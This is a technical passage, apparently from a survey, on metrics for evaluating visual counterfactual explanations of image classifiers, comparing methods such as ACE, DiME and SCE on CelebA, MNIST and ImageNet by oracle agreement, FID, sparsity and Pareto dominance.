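$$\text{LVS}_l = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} d_{\text{JS}}\left[o_l(x_i) \,\|\, o_l(x'_i)\right]$$

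Here $d_{\text{JS}}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the mean of the Kullback–Leibler divergences of the two probability distributions from their average. With base-2 logarithms, it ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

Unlike MNAC, the LVS takes the size of each shift into account. These are three of the attributes from the earlier MNAC example:

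| Attribute | Original | Counterfactual | Counted by MNAC | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 0.10 | 0.95 | yes | 0.62 |
| Mouth slightly open | 0.48 | 0.52 | yes | 0.001 |
| Wearing lipstick | 0.95 | 0.60 | no | 0.14 |

The LVS gives almost no weight to the mouth's accidental crossing of MNAC's threshold, but it does register the fading lipstick. It also scores each label separately. The target label should have a high LVS and unrelated labels a low one, and a person decides which other changes are acceptable. For instance, adding makeup to a face can reasonably change "wearing lipstick" but should not change "smiling". However, the LVS gives no single number for ranking methods and, like MNAC, misses any feature that has no label.

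### Three ways of making the edits

To test the scores, Hvilshøj and colleagues chose three methods that make very different edits. The pixel method applies the search that Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017 directly to pixels, and it tends to make tiny changes. The prototype method comes from Van Looveren and Klaise. Hvilshøj's team expected its edits to fall between those of the other two methods in quality, but most looked about as poor as the pixel method's.

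The generative method makes the largest changes on real pictures. Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021), in *ECINN*, had introduced it a few months earlier. It explains only invertible networks, which turn a picture into a code without losing any information, so that running the network backwards recovers the picture exactly. The network labels a picture by finding the class centre nearest to its code. To make a counterfactual, the method adds a multiple of the difference between two average codes:

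$$x' = g^{-1}\left(g(x) + \alpha \, (\bar{\mu}_{y'} - \bar{\mu}_y)\right)$$

Here $g$ is the invertible network, and $\bar{\mu}_y$ and $\bar{\mu}_{y'}$ are the average codes of the training pictures it assigns to the original and target classes. The smallest $\alpha$ that reaches the decision boundary, $\alpha_0$, gives a "tipping-point" counterfactual, and a larger value, $\frac{4}{5} + \frac{\alpha_0}{2}$, gives a "convincing" one. For a picture whose code lies at the centre of its class, $\alpha_0$ is 0.5 and the larger value is 1.05, which moves the code slightly past the centre of the target class.

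The comparison of scores used only the convincing version. That probably helps the generative method, since a picture deep inside the target class should be easier for any classifier to recognise. But the pixel and prototype methods explained a small convolutional network, and the label oracle had the same architecture with a different random start. The generative method's edits had to carry over to a different kind of network. Hvilshøj and colleagues, who wanted to test the scores rather than find the best method, warn that the architectures may account for some of the differences.

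### FakeMNIST: a dataset with a known answer

The *ECINN* paper also introduced FakeMNIST, a dataset made by giving each handwritten digit image in MNIST a random new label and colouring the first ten pixels of its top row according to that label. Those ten pixels are about 1.3% of the image, and a classifier can learn nothing useful from the rest, so a good counterfactual should change only those ten.

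| FakeMNIST | Pixel method | Prototype method | Generative method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label changed | 68.1% | 84.1% | 100% |
| Size of edit ($L_1 + L_2$) | 11.6 | 47.4 | 6.8 |
| IM1 (lower is better) | 1.22 | 1.03 | 0.68 |
| IM2 × 100 (lower is better) | 0.49 | 1.23 | 0.21 |
| FID on 256 features (lower is better) | 252.5 | 310.0 | 0.12 |
| Oracle score (higher is better) | 88.3% | 55.5% | 99.98% |

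The generative method does best on every score, and the LVS results show why. Hvilshøj and colleagues computed the LVS twice, once with an oracle for the new labels and once with an oracle for the original digits. The generative method had a high LVS on the new labels and an LVS of zero on the digits, so it changed the coloured pixels and left the handwriting alone. The other two methods had less effect on the new labels and a large effect on the digits.

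That last result doesn't fit well with the assumption behind the scores. If the pixel and prototype edits had exploited only the weights of the explained network, the digit oracle's output should have stayed about the same. Evidently the edits affected other networks too, though not in a way that made the edits good explanations.

### MNIST: a reversed ranking and an unstable score

The scores start to conflict on ordinary MNIST. The table covers the same edits and pixel scales as the earlier IM2 comparison, and Hvilshøj and colleagues also retrained the label oracle for each scale. They computed FID from 256 features of a small network with the same design as the one being explained, because Inception-v3 expects much larger images. These values therefore aren't comparable with ordinary FIDs.

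| MNIST | Size of edit | FID, −0.5 to 0.5 | FID, 0 to 1 | Oracle, −0.5 to 0.5 | Oracle, 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel method | 16.1 | 50.23 | 24.92 | 73.4% | 48.3% |
| Prototype method | 42.8 | 308.43 | 173.82 | 37.7% | 38.5% |
| Generative method | 99.2 | 90.73 | 37.89 | 93.1% | 91.9% |

The pixel method has a better FID than the generative method on both scales. But people find the target digit harder to recognise in the pixel method's edits, and the oracle score also ranks the generative method higher. This is the strongest result in favour of a second classifier, because FID alone would have led to the wrong choice.

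The same table shows that the oracle score can depend heavily on the oracle. Retraining the oracle lowered the pixel method's score from 73.4% to 48.3%, although the edits were the same, and moved the other two scores by little more than a point. An edit that clearly shows another digit scores about the same after retraining. A faintly altered digit may or may not be relabeled, seemingly depending on details of the second network's training, so the score was least stable for the edits it is meant to detect.

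The published margins of error don't reflect this, because they account only for the choice of test pictures. For the pixel method, they are less than one percentage point on each scale. Hvilshøj and colleagues also trained ten scoring networks from different random starts and found that the differences between the three methods were statistically significant. All ten networks had the same architecture, so the experiment does not show whether the result would hold with a different one.

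The size of an edit also predicts its oracle score poorly. The pixel method made much smaller edits than the prototype method on MNIST but scored almost twice as high on the first scale, and the same order appears on FakeMNIST. This may be because the prototype method's edits look less like any real digit, as its very high FID suggests, and separately trained networks often disagree about such pictures. A low oracle score may therefore indicate either an unrealistic picture or an adversarial one.

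### CelebA-HQ: adding and removing makeup

For a harder test, Hvilshøj and colleagues used faces from CelebA-HQ, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, and a classifier for makeup.

| CelebA-HQ | Pixel method | Prototype method | Generative method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label changed | 96.1% | 81.1% | 99.3% |
| Size of edit | 147 | 344 | 684 |
| IM1 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.03 |
| IM2 × 100 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| FID on 256 features | 205.6 | 484.1 | 98.4 |
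| Oracle score | 82.8% | 32.8% | 89.9% |

The generative method comes last on IM1 and IM2, though both scores barely separate the methods. This time it has the best FID. It also has the best oracle score, but it leads the pixel method by only about seven points. About five in six of the pixel method's successful flips carried over to the label oracle, even though Hvilshøj and colleagues describe its changes as tiny and adversarial-like. On this dataset, the oracle score is therefore a weak filter for the kind of edits that motivated it.

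The oracle's errors also limit what its score can show. Suppose the explained classifier and a makeup oracle give the same label to 92% of unedited photographs. Useless edits, which flip the classifier without affecting the oracle, would still score 8%, because the two would now agree on the photographs where they had disagreed. Even perfectly realistic photographs of the target class would score only about 92%. A reader can't tell whether the generative method's 89.9% is close to the best possible score or well below it without knowing how often the classifier and oracle agree on unedited photographs.

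For more detail, Hvilshøj and colleagues computed the LVS for five labels: makeup, two that should go with it ("wearing lipstick" and "attractive") and two less related ones ("high cheekbones" and "smiling"). The generative method had the larger effect on makeup and its two related labels, and a similarly small effect on the others. The prototype method had less effect on all five, which the researchers took as a sign that its edits were specific to the explained classifier.

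### The same check for predicted numbers

A network that estimates a person's age has no label to flip. *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* therefore adapts the oracle score by training a second age estimator and measuring how far apart the two estimates are on the edited photographs:

$$\text{Oracle MAE} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left| r(x'_i) - o(x'_i) \right|$$

Here $r$ is the explained estimator, $o$ is the second one, and MAE stands for mean absolute error. Lower is better.

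Ha and Bender built the explained estimator by adding a new final layer to an existing face classifier and training only that layer. A second estimator made the same way would have shared nearly all its weights with the first, and probably its vulnerabilities too, so they retrained the whole second network.

They edited young faces towards an estimate of 80 and old faces towards 10. A version of ACE adapted to this task had an Oracle MAE of 0.260, and a method that edits the code of a diffusion autoencoder had 0.184. Ages were on a scale from 0 to 1, so if 1 stands for 100 years, the two estimators differed on average by 26 years for ACE and 18 years for the other method. Ha and Bender say such estimators typically have an error of about 0.05 on ordinary photographs. Two estimators with that error would differ by at most 0.10 on average, so most of the disagreement probably comes from the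 edits.

The autoencoder method's edits carried over better to a second classifier but were less minimal. They changed 3.61 labelled attributes on average, compared with 2.68 for the adapted ACE, and kept less of the person's identity. The adapted ACE mostly altered skin texture, whereas the autoencoder method changed the shape of the face and added accessories.

### Disagreement as a success

*Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations* had used a second network, the oracle, in the opposite way. Its authors were looking for "non-trivial" edits, which are those on which the two networks *disagree*. One figure shows edited pictures of a bald man that change a baldness classifier's answer. In two of them, the man is still bald according to both the oracle and human viewers. The authors value those two most because they show that something other than hair affects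 the classifier.

The choice between the two rules can change which method scores higher. On the age task, the best variant of DiVE beat Progressive Exaggeration by 51.1% to 5.1% in non-trivial edits. If agreement were the aim, the same results would put Progressive Exaggeration ahead, by about 95% to 49%.

Both rules have some justification, because a label oracle can disagree with the explained classifier for two reasons. The edit may be adversarial noise, which the oracle should reject, or it may have exposed a shortcut, a cue that the explained classifier uses and the oracle does not. People want explanations to reveal such shortcuts. Hvilshøj and colleagues acknowledged part of this difficulty, writing that their score might reveal more about the oracle than about the explained model.

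### Distilled copies

In 2025 Bender and colleagues changed what the second classifier learns. They trained it to imitate the explained classifier, a procedure known as distillation, and started it from different random weights. The copy should pick up the original's general habits, including its shortcuts, but not the accidental weak points of its particular weights. Their non-adversarial rate (NA) is the share of successful flips that the copy reproduces:

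$$\text{NA} = \frac{N_{\text{flipped by both}}}{N_{\text{flipped}}}$$

The difference from a label oracle is clearest when the explained classifier is wrong about what matters. Suppose that most photographs of smiling people in the training data have a small tag in the corner, and that the smile classifier has learned to respond to the tag and ignore the mouth. Someone asks why it labelled a tagged photograph "smiling". There are three possible edits, and three possible second classifiers to check them with:

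| Edit | Explained classifier | Label oracle, untagged training data | Label oracle, same tagged data | Distilled copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes the tag, keeps the smile | flips | no flip: marked wrong | depends on what it learned | flips: marked right |
| Removes the tag and the smile | flips | flips: marked right | flips: marked right | flips: marked right |
| Adds invisible noise | flips | probably no flip | probably no flip | probably no flip |

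The first edit is faithful, but it fails because a label oracle that learned from untagged photographs still labels the face "smiling". The second edit passes, although it wrongly suggests that the mouth matters. A method therefore scores better with this oracle if it hides the classifier's mistake.

Training the oracle on the same tagged photographs might help, because it might learn the same shortcut. But it might instead learn to use the mouth, or both cues, so the score for the faithful edit depends on which cues the oracle happened to learn.

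The distilled copy gives the right answer here if it has learned to use the tag, which depends on the pictures used for distillation. If every smiling face in them has a tag and no other face does, a copy that uses only the mouth can match the original's output on every picture. Only photographs in which the two cues conflict, such as a tagged face that isn't smiling, show which cue the original uses.

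No distilled copy can distinguish the first two edits, though. The copy's prediction flips for both because both remove the tag, and the needless change to the mouth does not lower the score. Detecting that change requires a different kind of score, such as one for minimality.

### How many flips carry over

Bender and colleagues compared four methods on two CelebA classifiers without a planted feature. The last column, the flip rate multiplied by NA, is the share of all attempts that flipped both networks.

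| Task and method | Flip rate | NA | Both flip, share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smile: ACE | 99.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| Smile: DiME | 100.0% | 91.0% | 91.0% |
| Smile: FastDiME | 100.0% | 78.0% | 78.0% |
| Smile: SCE | 81.0% | 92.6% | 75.0% |
| Blond hair: ACE | 51.0% | 80.4% | 41.0% |
| Blond hair: DiME | 92.0% | 64.1% | 59.0% |
| Blond hair: FastDiME | 75.0% | 52.3% | 39.2% |
| Blond hair: SCE | 91.0% | 97.8% | 89.0% |

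On smiles, most flips carry over to the copy. On blond hair, DiME has the highest flip rate of the four methods, 92.0%, but the copy reproduced only 64.1% of its flips, so more than a third may depend on quirks of one network. All the methods except SCE have a lower NA on hair than on smiles. Changing hair colour affects a much larger part of the picture, and Bender and colleagues suggest that flips become harder as the classes grow further apart. If a search can't easily recolour the hair, it may instead produce a faint pattern that flips the classifier.

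These results are also evidence that a generative model does not keep adversarial changes out by itself, since all four methods use a diffusion model. The diffusion model does help, because removing it from SCE cut the method's NA from 96.1% to 41.4% in a test on synthetic pictures.

SCE has an advantage on this score. It distils a smoother copy of the explained classifier and follows that copy's gradient, the direction in which changing the pixels most affects the output, rather than the classifier's own. It stops when the explained classifier's prediction flips. Its edits therefore tend to work on two networks before they are tested on the scoring copy, a third network. This may well produce better explanations, but the method and the score are based on the same idea, so a high NA for SCE is weaker evidence than the same figure for DiME or ACE.

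NA has the selection problem of every score that covers only successful flips. On the synthetic pictures, ACE flipped 3.4% of decisions and had an NA of 100%. The non-adversarial flip rate (NAFR) counts failures too. It appeared in January 2026 in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026), a workshop paper by Bender and Morik, and Bender and colleagues used it again in the full version that October:

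$$\text{NAFR} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x'_i) = y'_i\right] \cdot \mathbf{1}\left[f_{\text{copy}}(x'_i) = y'_i\right]$$

Here $N$ is the number of photographs attempted. With one edit per photograph, NAFR is the flip rate times NA, as in the last column of the table. Ranking by NAFR instead of NA changes the order on smiles, where SCE has the second-highest NA but the lowest NAFR because it left 19% of the decisions unchanged.

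In the October version, each method makes two edits per photograph, and NAFR uses the edit that makes the classifier being explained most confident in the target class. This favours methods whose edits go well past the decision boundary. It also means a published NAFR is not exactly comparable with one calculated by multiplying older figures.

*Faithful, Sufficient and Understandable* (2026) applies both rates to graphs, such as the diagrams of atoms and bonds that represent molecules. Changing a single atom is as sparse as an edit can be, and the change is easy to see, unlike a blurry patch of pixels. But the edit may still change only the explained classifier's prediction and not the second one's, so even a sparse, readable edit can be adversarial.

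### Patterns that fool both networks

A second classifier can expose only weaknesses it does not share, a limit that Bender and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 paper. A pattern that fools every classifier trained on the same data passes both NA and NAFR, whether or not it means anything to a person. If it also fools the network that predicts attributes, it can score well on sparsity.

Such patterns are plausible if, as *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* argues, networks trained separately on similar data are likely to pick up the same faint but predictive patterns. Distillation may increase the overlap, because the copy is trained on the original's outputs. A copy identical to the original would confirm every flip, including those caused by invisible noise. A useful copy has to share the original's shortcuts but not its accidental weaknesses, and no score so far measures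 whether a copy does this.

It is also debatable whether a metric should filter out a weakness peculiar to one network. If a bank or a hospital uses that network, its response to a faint pattern is part of how it makes decisions. NA filters out that response because a retrained copy would behave differently. This suits someone who wants to know what a classifier has learned from its data better than someone auditing a particular system.

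Visible edits can also exploit the blind spot. In 2025 Bender and colleagues reported that SCE sometimes removed a smile by covering it with heavy makeup, or outlined the face in black without touching the mouth. They presented these as two strategies the classifier had learned. In 2026 SCE had an NAFR of 96.5% on a hair-colour classifier trained on skewed data, but Bender and colleagues described the masks and textures it painted on faces as meaningless edits that happened to transfer. The scores fit both interpretations, because a flip in the second classifier shows only that the two networks respond alike.

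A method can score even better by replacing the whole picture. Bender and colleagues note that it could get a perfect NAFR by returning the same typical example of the target class for every input. In the smile example, edit C replaces the picture with a photograph of a different smiling person, and any competent smile classifier would confirm the flip.

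## How the criteria pull against each other, and what should count

Invisible noise scores well on minimality and a swapped-in photograph of another person scores badly, but scoring them with a second classifier tends to give the opposite result. Researchers therefore report several scores side by side, and these often conflict.

### A picture with two directions

Suppose only two things can change in a photograph of a face. The mouth, $m$, runs from 0 (closed) to 8 (a typical smile). The strength of a faint pixel pattern, $n$, is close to 0 in every real photograph. A smile classifier computes the score $s = 3m + 4n - 12$ and converts it into a probability of "smiling", $1/(1 + e^{-s})$. The original photograph has $m = 0$ and $n = 0$.

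| Edit | Mouth | Pattern | Probability of "smiling" | Distance | Distance if the cheeks move too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest point on the decision boundary | 1.44 | 1.92 | 50% | 2.4 | – |
| Nearest realistic point on the boundary | 4 | 0 | 50% | 4 | 5 |
| Realistic and confident | 5 | 0 | 95% | 5 | 6.25 |
| Typical smile | 8 | 0 | over 99.9% | 8 | 10 |

The shortest path to the boundary follows the classifier's weights, (3, 4), and is 12/5 = 2.4 units long. It barely moves the mouth and adds far more of the pattern than any real photograph contains, so the result is an adversarial example. A realistic edit has to leave the pattern unchanged, so it needs 4 units to reach the boundary and another unit to raise the classifier's confidence to 95%.

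The last column adds a generative model that has learned from real faces that smiles raise the cheeks by 3 units for every 4 units the mouth moves. The classifier in this example ignores cheeks, so the extra movement makes the edit a quarter longer without making the classifier more confident. Oueslati and colleagues saw a similar effect in C-VCE, their diffusion method of July 2026. When they used it to make faces male, it removed makeup but kept long hair, which some men in CelebA have. They attribute both results to correlations in the training data.

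The faint pattern has the larger weight in this example because a real image has thousands of faint directions and few visible ones. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of 49,152 pixel values by 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. Shifting every value by 1/255 in whichever direction raises the score increases it by 1.93 over a distance of 0.87. Changing 2,400 values around the mouth by 0.2 each increases it by at most 4.8 over a distance of 9.8. Per unit of distance, the invisible noise raises the score about four and a half times as much.

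Realism and minimality also limit each other when both are measured with FID. Sevellec and colleagues do this for *CounterFlow*. They compute a target FID, which compares the edits with images of the target class, and a source FID, which compares them with the images they came from. The square root of FID obeys the triangle inequality, so

$$\sqrt{\text{FID}_{\text{source}}} + \sqrt{\text{FID}_{\text{target}}} \geq \sqrt{\text{FID}_{\text{between}}}$$

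where the right-hand side compares the source images with the target images. If those two sets have an FID of 100, a method with a source FID of 25 cannot get its target FID below 25. A method can improve both scores only while it is above this limit. There is often room to do so. When Sevellec and colleagues trained their model on random pairs of images instead of similar ones, both FIDs got worse.

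### Three pairs of animals

ACE's developers tested it on three pairs of ImageNet classes, turning each animal into the other. They ran it once with a penalty on the $L_1$ distance from the original and once with an $L_2$ penalty. The $L_2$ penalty is small for small changes, so it allows broader edits. One of the classes is sorrel, a reddish-brown horse. S³ measures how similar the original and the edit are according to a network trained without labels.

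| Pair | Penalty | Flip rate | S³ (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) | Split FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian cat, Persian cat | $L_1$ | 85% | 0.847 | 93.6 | 156.7 |
| | $L_2$ | 97% | 0.781 | 107.3 | 160.4 |
| Cheetah, cougar | $L_1$ | 77% | 0.909 | 70.2 | 100.5 |
| | $L_2$ | 95% | 0.879 | 74.1 | 102.5 |
| Zebra, sorrel | $L_1$ | 47% | 0.915 | 84.5 | 122.7 |
| | $L_2$ | 81% | 0.904 | 67.7 | 98.4 |

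With $L_2$, more decisions flip and S³ falls for all three pairs. For the two pairs of cats, FID also gets worse. Some of the decline may come from the photographs that flipped only with $L_2$, since these are probably harder to edit.

FID improves only for the zebras and sorrels. Broad edits may suit a change that covers the whole animal in stripes, but the flip rate also rose from 47% to 81%, and FID tends to fall when it is computed on more images. The same effect should have lowered FID for $L_2$ on the other two pairs, but FID rose, so the true loss of realism there is probably larger than the table shows.

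Jeanneret and colleagues concluded that the field still lacked a suitable test for pictures as complex as ImageNet's. The ImageNet classifier also uses an animal's surroundings. They consider it unsound to pick a target class without knowing anything about the picture.

### Varied explanations

A classifier may respond to several features, so some researchers want a method to produce several different edits of the same photograph. DiME's edits were about twice as varied as ACE's, with an average LPIPS between edits of 0.213 compared with 0.110.

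ACE scores lower because it makes smaller edits. DiME covers more of the photograph with noise, so the diffusion model has more to redraw and its results can differ more between runs. Jeanneret and colleagues kept the noise in ACE low because more noise could erase the original class before the search began. They also left out the step that restores original pixels, to make the comparison fairer. Varying the number of denoising steps between runs raised ACE's score only to 0.144.

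With an ordinary distance such as $L_2$, limiting the size of edits unavoidably limits their diversity, because two edited images that are each within 5 units of the original can be at most 10 units apart.

Bender and colleagues avoid this in their 2025 paper by comparing the directions of two edits instead of their distance. If $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ are the changes that the edits make to a list of meaningful features, such as CelebA's attributes, then

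$$\text{Diversity} = 1 - \cos(\Delta_1, \Delta_2)$$

The score is 0% when two edits change the same features in the same proportions and 100% when they change unrelated features, however small the edits are. On a smile classifier, the paper's own method, SCE, scored 72.9%, compared with 42.4% for DiME and 19.2% for ACE. SCE prevents each new edit from repeating earlier changes.

Diversity in this sense can benefit from sparsity, which means changing few features at a time. When Bender and colleagues removed SCE's sparsity mechanism in a test on synthetic pictures of squares, sparsity fell from 95.4% to 61.7% and diversity fell from 95.5% to 6.5%. If every edit changes all the features that matter, a second edit has little room to differ from the first.

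### Varying the design of a diffusion method

Comparisons between published methods change many things at once. Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, instead changed one design choice at a time. They made 92,400 edits of ImageNet photographs for seven classifiers and tested two choices that DVCE, the diffusion method by Augustin and colleagues, combines:

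- **Clean-image prediction.** At each denoising step, the method first estimates the finished image and shows that to the classifier, because most classifiers have never seen noisy pictures.
- **Cone projection.** The classifier's gradient, which steers the edit, often points towards adversarial noise. The method therefore takes the gradient of a second, robust classifier, one trained to resist such noise, and turns it until it is within 30° of the first gradient.

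The table shows the results for ConvNeXt, one of the two most accurate classifiers in the study. The AlexNet and Swin columns give the share of all edits that these two other classifiers assign to the target class. Väth and colleagues computed FID from 64 features, so the FID values are much lower than usual. The first three rows use related classes, such as cheetah and leopard, and the last uses less related ones, such as cheetah and pizza.

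| Setting | ConvNeXt flips | AlexNet sees the target | Swin sees the target | LPIPS (lower is closer) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both design choices | 95% | 36% | 54% | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Without cone projection | 83% | 6% | 20% | 0.25 | 0.97 |
| Without clean-image prediction | 37% | 29% | 24% | 0.26 | 1.17 |
| Both, less related target class | 72% | 13% | 23% | 0.31 | 1.26 |

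Without cone projection, the edits stay closer to the originals and most still flip ConvNeXt's prediction, but the other classifiers rarely predict the target class. As in the two-direction example, the smaller edit is the adversarial one. A comparison based only on flip rate and LPIPS might miss this, since the flip rate falls by 12 points while LPIPS improves.

The opposite happened when the robust classifier was the one being explained. Its prediction flipped in 84% of attempts, and the other four standard-trained classifiers assigned 66% to 76% of the edits to the target class. But these edits, which changed what the picture showed, were larger, with LPIPS rising to 0.38, and less like real photographs, with FID rising to 1.87.

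Cone projection makes edits more meaningful, but it can also add features that the explained classifier does not use. Väth and colleagues found this by including a network with random weights, which had not been trained to recognize cheetahs or leopards and never assigned an edit to the target class. Trained classifiers still assigned 14% to 23% of the edits generated for it to the target class. Without cone projection, the share fell to 4% or less, so the robust classifier must have supplied the visible changes.

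Väth and colleagues recommend discarding every edit that fails to flip the explained classifier's prediction. This removes all the random network's edits, but it would not help if faint noise flipped a trained classifier's prediction while the robust classifier supplied the visible part of the edit.

### COUT: the flip and its sparsity in one curve

Some scores try to combine two criteria. COUT, short for counterfactual transition, comes from a 2022 paper by Khorram and Fuxin and rewards edits that need only a few pixels to change the decision. The calculation has four steps:

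1. Rank the pixels by how much the edit changed them.
2. Starting from the original, copy pixels over from the edit in $T$ equal batches, with the most changed pixels first. This gives a series of images from $x^{(0)}$, the original, to $x^{(T)}$, the finished edit.
3. Record the classifier's probabilities for the original class and the target class at every stage.
4. Subtract the area under the original class's curve from the area under the target class's curve.

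With $y$ for the original class and $y'$ for the target class,

$$A_c = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \frac{p(c \mid x^{(t)}) + p(c \mid x^{(t+1)})}{2} \qquad \text{COUT} = A_{y'} - A_y$$

The score ranges from −1 to 1, and higher is better. Suppose that two edits add a smile and $T$ is 4. These are the probabilities of "smiling":

| Edit | Original | 25% copied | 50% copied | 75% copied | Finished edit | COUT |
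|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change concentrated in the mouth | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| Change spread over the picture | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.95 | −0.44 |

A negative value means the original class had the higher probability on average during the edit. It does not mean the edit failed, since both edits in this example end at 95% confidence. An edit that never flips the decision usually has a negative score too, so a negative average over many photographs can come from successful or failed edits.

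*Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a COUT of −0.28 for DiME on CelebA-HQ smiles, although DiME flipped 90% of the decisions. Qiao, Liu and colleagues interpret negative values as a lack of confidence in the flip. Another possible reason is that DiME redraws the whole face, so its useful changes may be spread over many pixels.

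A method's COUT score also depends heavily on how the method is set up. For the same dataset and task, Jeanneret and colleagues had reported a COUT of 0.65 for DiME, with a flip rate of 97%. They had first strengthened its steering, because the default settings gave a flip rate of only 41%. DiME had a better COUT than ACE in their table, but in the table by Qiao and colleagues, ACE scores 0.24 and DiME −0.28.

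COUT does not check realism. An attack that flips the decision by changing a single pixel would score close to 1, because the first batch contains the entire change. The intermediate images are also collages of two pictures, and a classifier's response to a collage may be poor evidence of how it responds to either picture.

### Comparing methods without a single winner

Another way to get a single score is to average the criteria. Qiao and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to rate edits from 1 to 10 for validity, sparsity, proximity and realism, and took the mean. Their own method, CECAS, came first on seven of eight tasks. But an edit that scores 2 for validity and 10 for everything else has the same mean as one that scores 8 on all four, even though the first doesn't explain the classifier's decision.

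Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, points out that many criteria for counterfactuals contradict each other and that experiments have found no single best method. Stefanowski recommends comparing them by Pareto dominance, a concept from economics. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The options that nothing dominates form the Pareto front. Suppose there are three methods:

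| Method | Flip rate | LPIPS (lower is better) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 95% | 0.30 | 12 |
| Q | 85% | 0.20 | 8 |
| R | 84% | 0.25 | 10 |

Q dominates R, so there is no reason to choose R on these three scores. P flips more decisions than Q but makes larger and less realistic edits, so neither dominates the other and both are on the Pareto front.

If someone has to choose, Stefanowski suggests the ideal-point method, which picks the option closest to a point combining the best value on each criterion, here 95%, 0.20 and 8. If the gap between P and Q counts as 1 on every criterion, P is $\sqrt{0^2 + 1^2 + 1^2} = 1.41$ from the ideal point and Q is 1 away, so Q wins. Without FID, they would tie. Small edits also improve FID against the original photographs, so Q wins partly because the comparison counts nearly the same advantage twice.

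Dominance is informative only if the criteria are well chosen. A fourth method that added invisible noise might flip 100% of decisions with an LPIPS of 0.01 and an FID of 0.1, and it would then dominate P, Q and R. Adding the non-adversarial rate, the share of flips that a distilled copy of the classifier reproduces, would probably bring P and Q back onto the Pareto front.

Adding a criterion changed the result of a real comparison in the same way. On CelebA, ACE with $L_2$ beats DiME on all seven realism, minimality and COUT scores in the ACE paper, for both smiles and age. When diversity is also counted, DiME returns to the Pareto front because ACE no longer beats it on every score.

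The comparison between C-VCE and L-DVCE has no overall winner either:

| Score on CelebA smiles | L-DVCE | C-VCE |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 99.84% | 97.88% |
| Same person recognised | 95.1% | 94.5% |
| Face detector finds no face | 3.84% | 2.44% |
| Average pixel change ($L_1$) | 0.0227 | 0.0156 |
| Windowed FID | 11.65 | 11.42 |

Out of 10,000 photographs, L-DVCE flips the classifier's prediction on 196 more than C-VCE, but it also damages 140 more so badly that the detector no longer finds a face. If all the damaged faces are among the flips, L-DVCE produces 9,600 usable edits and C-VCE produces 9,544. The better method then depends on how much a user minds larger edits.

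Each of these rows also describes only one setting, and a method can usually gain flips by editing more strongly. Oueslati and colleagues therefore ran both methods at five strengths and plotted flip rate against error. At any given flip rate, C-VCE had the smaller $L_1$ error. But they kept L-DVCE's distance penalty fixed, and a different penalty might have improved its curve.

Stefanowski applies Pareto dominance to individual explanations. Several methods each explain the same decision, and the user sees the explanations on the Pareto front. FID cannot be used to select them because it cannot be computed for a single image.

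### Should an ugly edit count?

Pareto dominance does not determine which criteria to compare, and researchers disagree most about realism. Jeanneret and colleagues argue in the ACE paper that unrealistic artefacts make an explanation ambiguous. Suppose an edit puts a glaring white patch over a closed mouth and the classifier labels the image "smiling". The edit does not show whether the classifier detected the patch as teeth or responded erratically to an image unlike any in its training data.

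Bender and colleagues argued in 2025 that the goal of image editing is a good picture, while the goal of explanation is to find out what a classifier uses. If the classifier relies on something odd in the background, the explanation has to show it, so they prefer a revealing edit even if it is ugly.

They still use realism to guide the search, but not to decide which method is best. In the test with squares, removing the diffusion model from SCE cut the flip rate from 100% to 48.5% and the gain from 93.4% to 32.8%. Gain is the share of a classifier's errors that disappears after retraining with the help of the edits.

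Qiao and colleagues would restrict edits further. CECAS penalises changes to spurious features even when the classifier relies on them, because they argue that such changes rarely give people anything meaningful to act on. For example, when ACE made women look older, it sometimes put dark patches on their chins. Qiao and colleagues count these patches as a fault and trace them to the correlation between beards and age in men. But if the age classifier does respond to dark chins on women, someone checking it for mistakes would want to know. Their results suggest that the penalty hides this kind of reliance. As they strengthened it, CECAS flipped fewer smile decisions, which they take as a sign that many of the earlier flips had relied on spurious features.

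### Leaving out realism and proximity

Väth and colleagues recommended in 2023 that every study report flip rate, the predictions of several other classifiers, LPIPS and FID. But in the October 2026 paper that introduced DiDAE, Bender and colleagues report no FID, LPIPS, face similarity or pixel distance. They object that proximity scores reward many small, scattered changes, and that scores such as FID evaluate a set of images rather than a single explanation. They also consider sparsity, the non-adversarial rate and other scores based on trained networks sufficient.

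The objection to FID is sound, but it doesn't apply to face detectors or density estimates, which judge images one at a time.

Proximity scores can catch pictures that have changed far too much, although the objection to them holds for pixel distances and invisible noise. On CelebA, the sparsity and diversity scores in this paper depend only on blondness and maleness. Suppose a method explains why a classifier called a woman blond by returning photographs of two strangers, a dark-haired woman and a blond man. Each differs from the original in one of the two features, so both edits have perfect sparsity, and together they have perfect diversity. If the classifier uses both hair colour and sex, both edits may also change its prediction and that of its distilled copy. Only a score for identity or proximity would detect that the original woman has been replaced.

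Bender and colleagues' own results help show whether the remaining scores are enough. On hair colour, SCE had the highest non-adversarial flip rate (NAFR), 96.5% against 58.9% for DiDAE, even though it painted masks and textures on faces. They note in a caption to sample images that SCE's "high NAFR does not penalize" such edits. Readers who saw only the flip rates would choose SCE.

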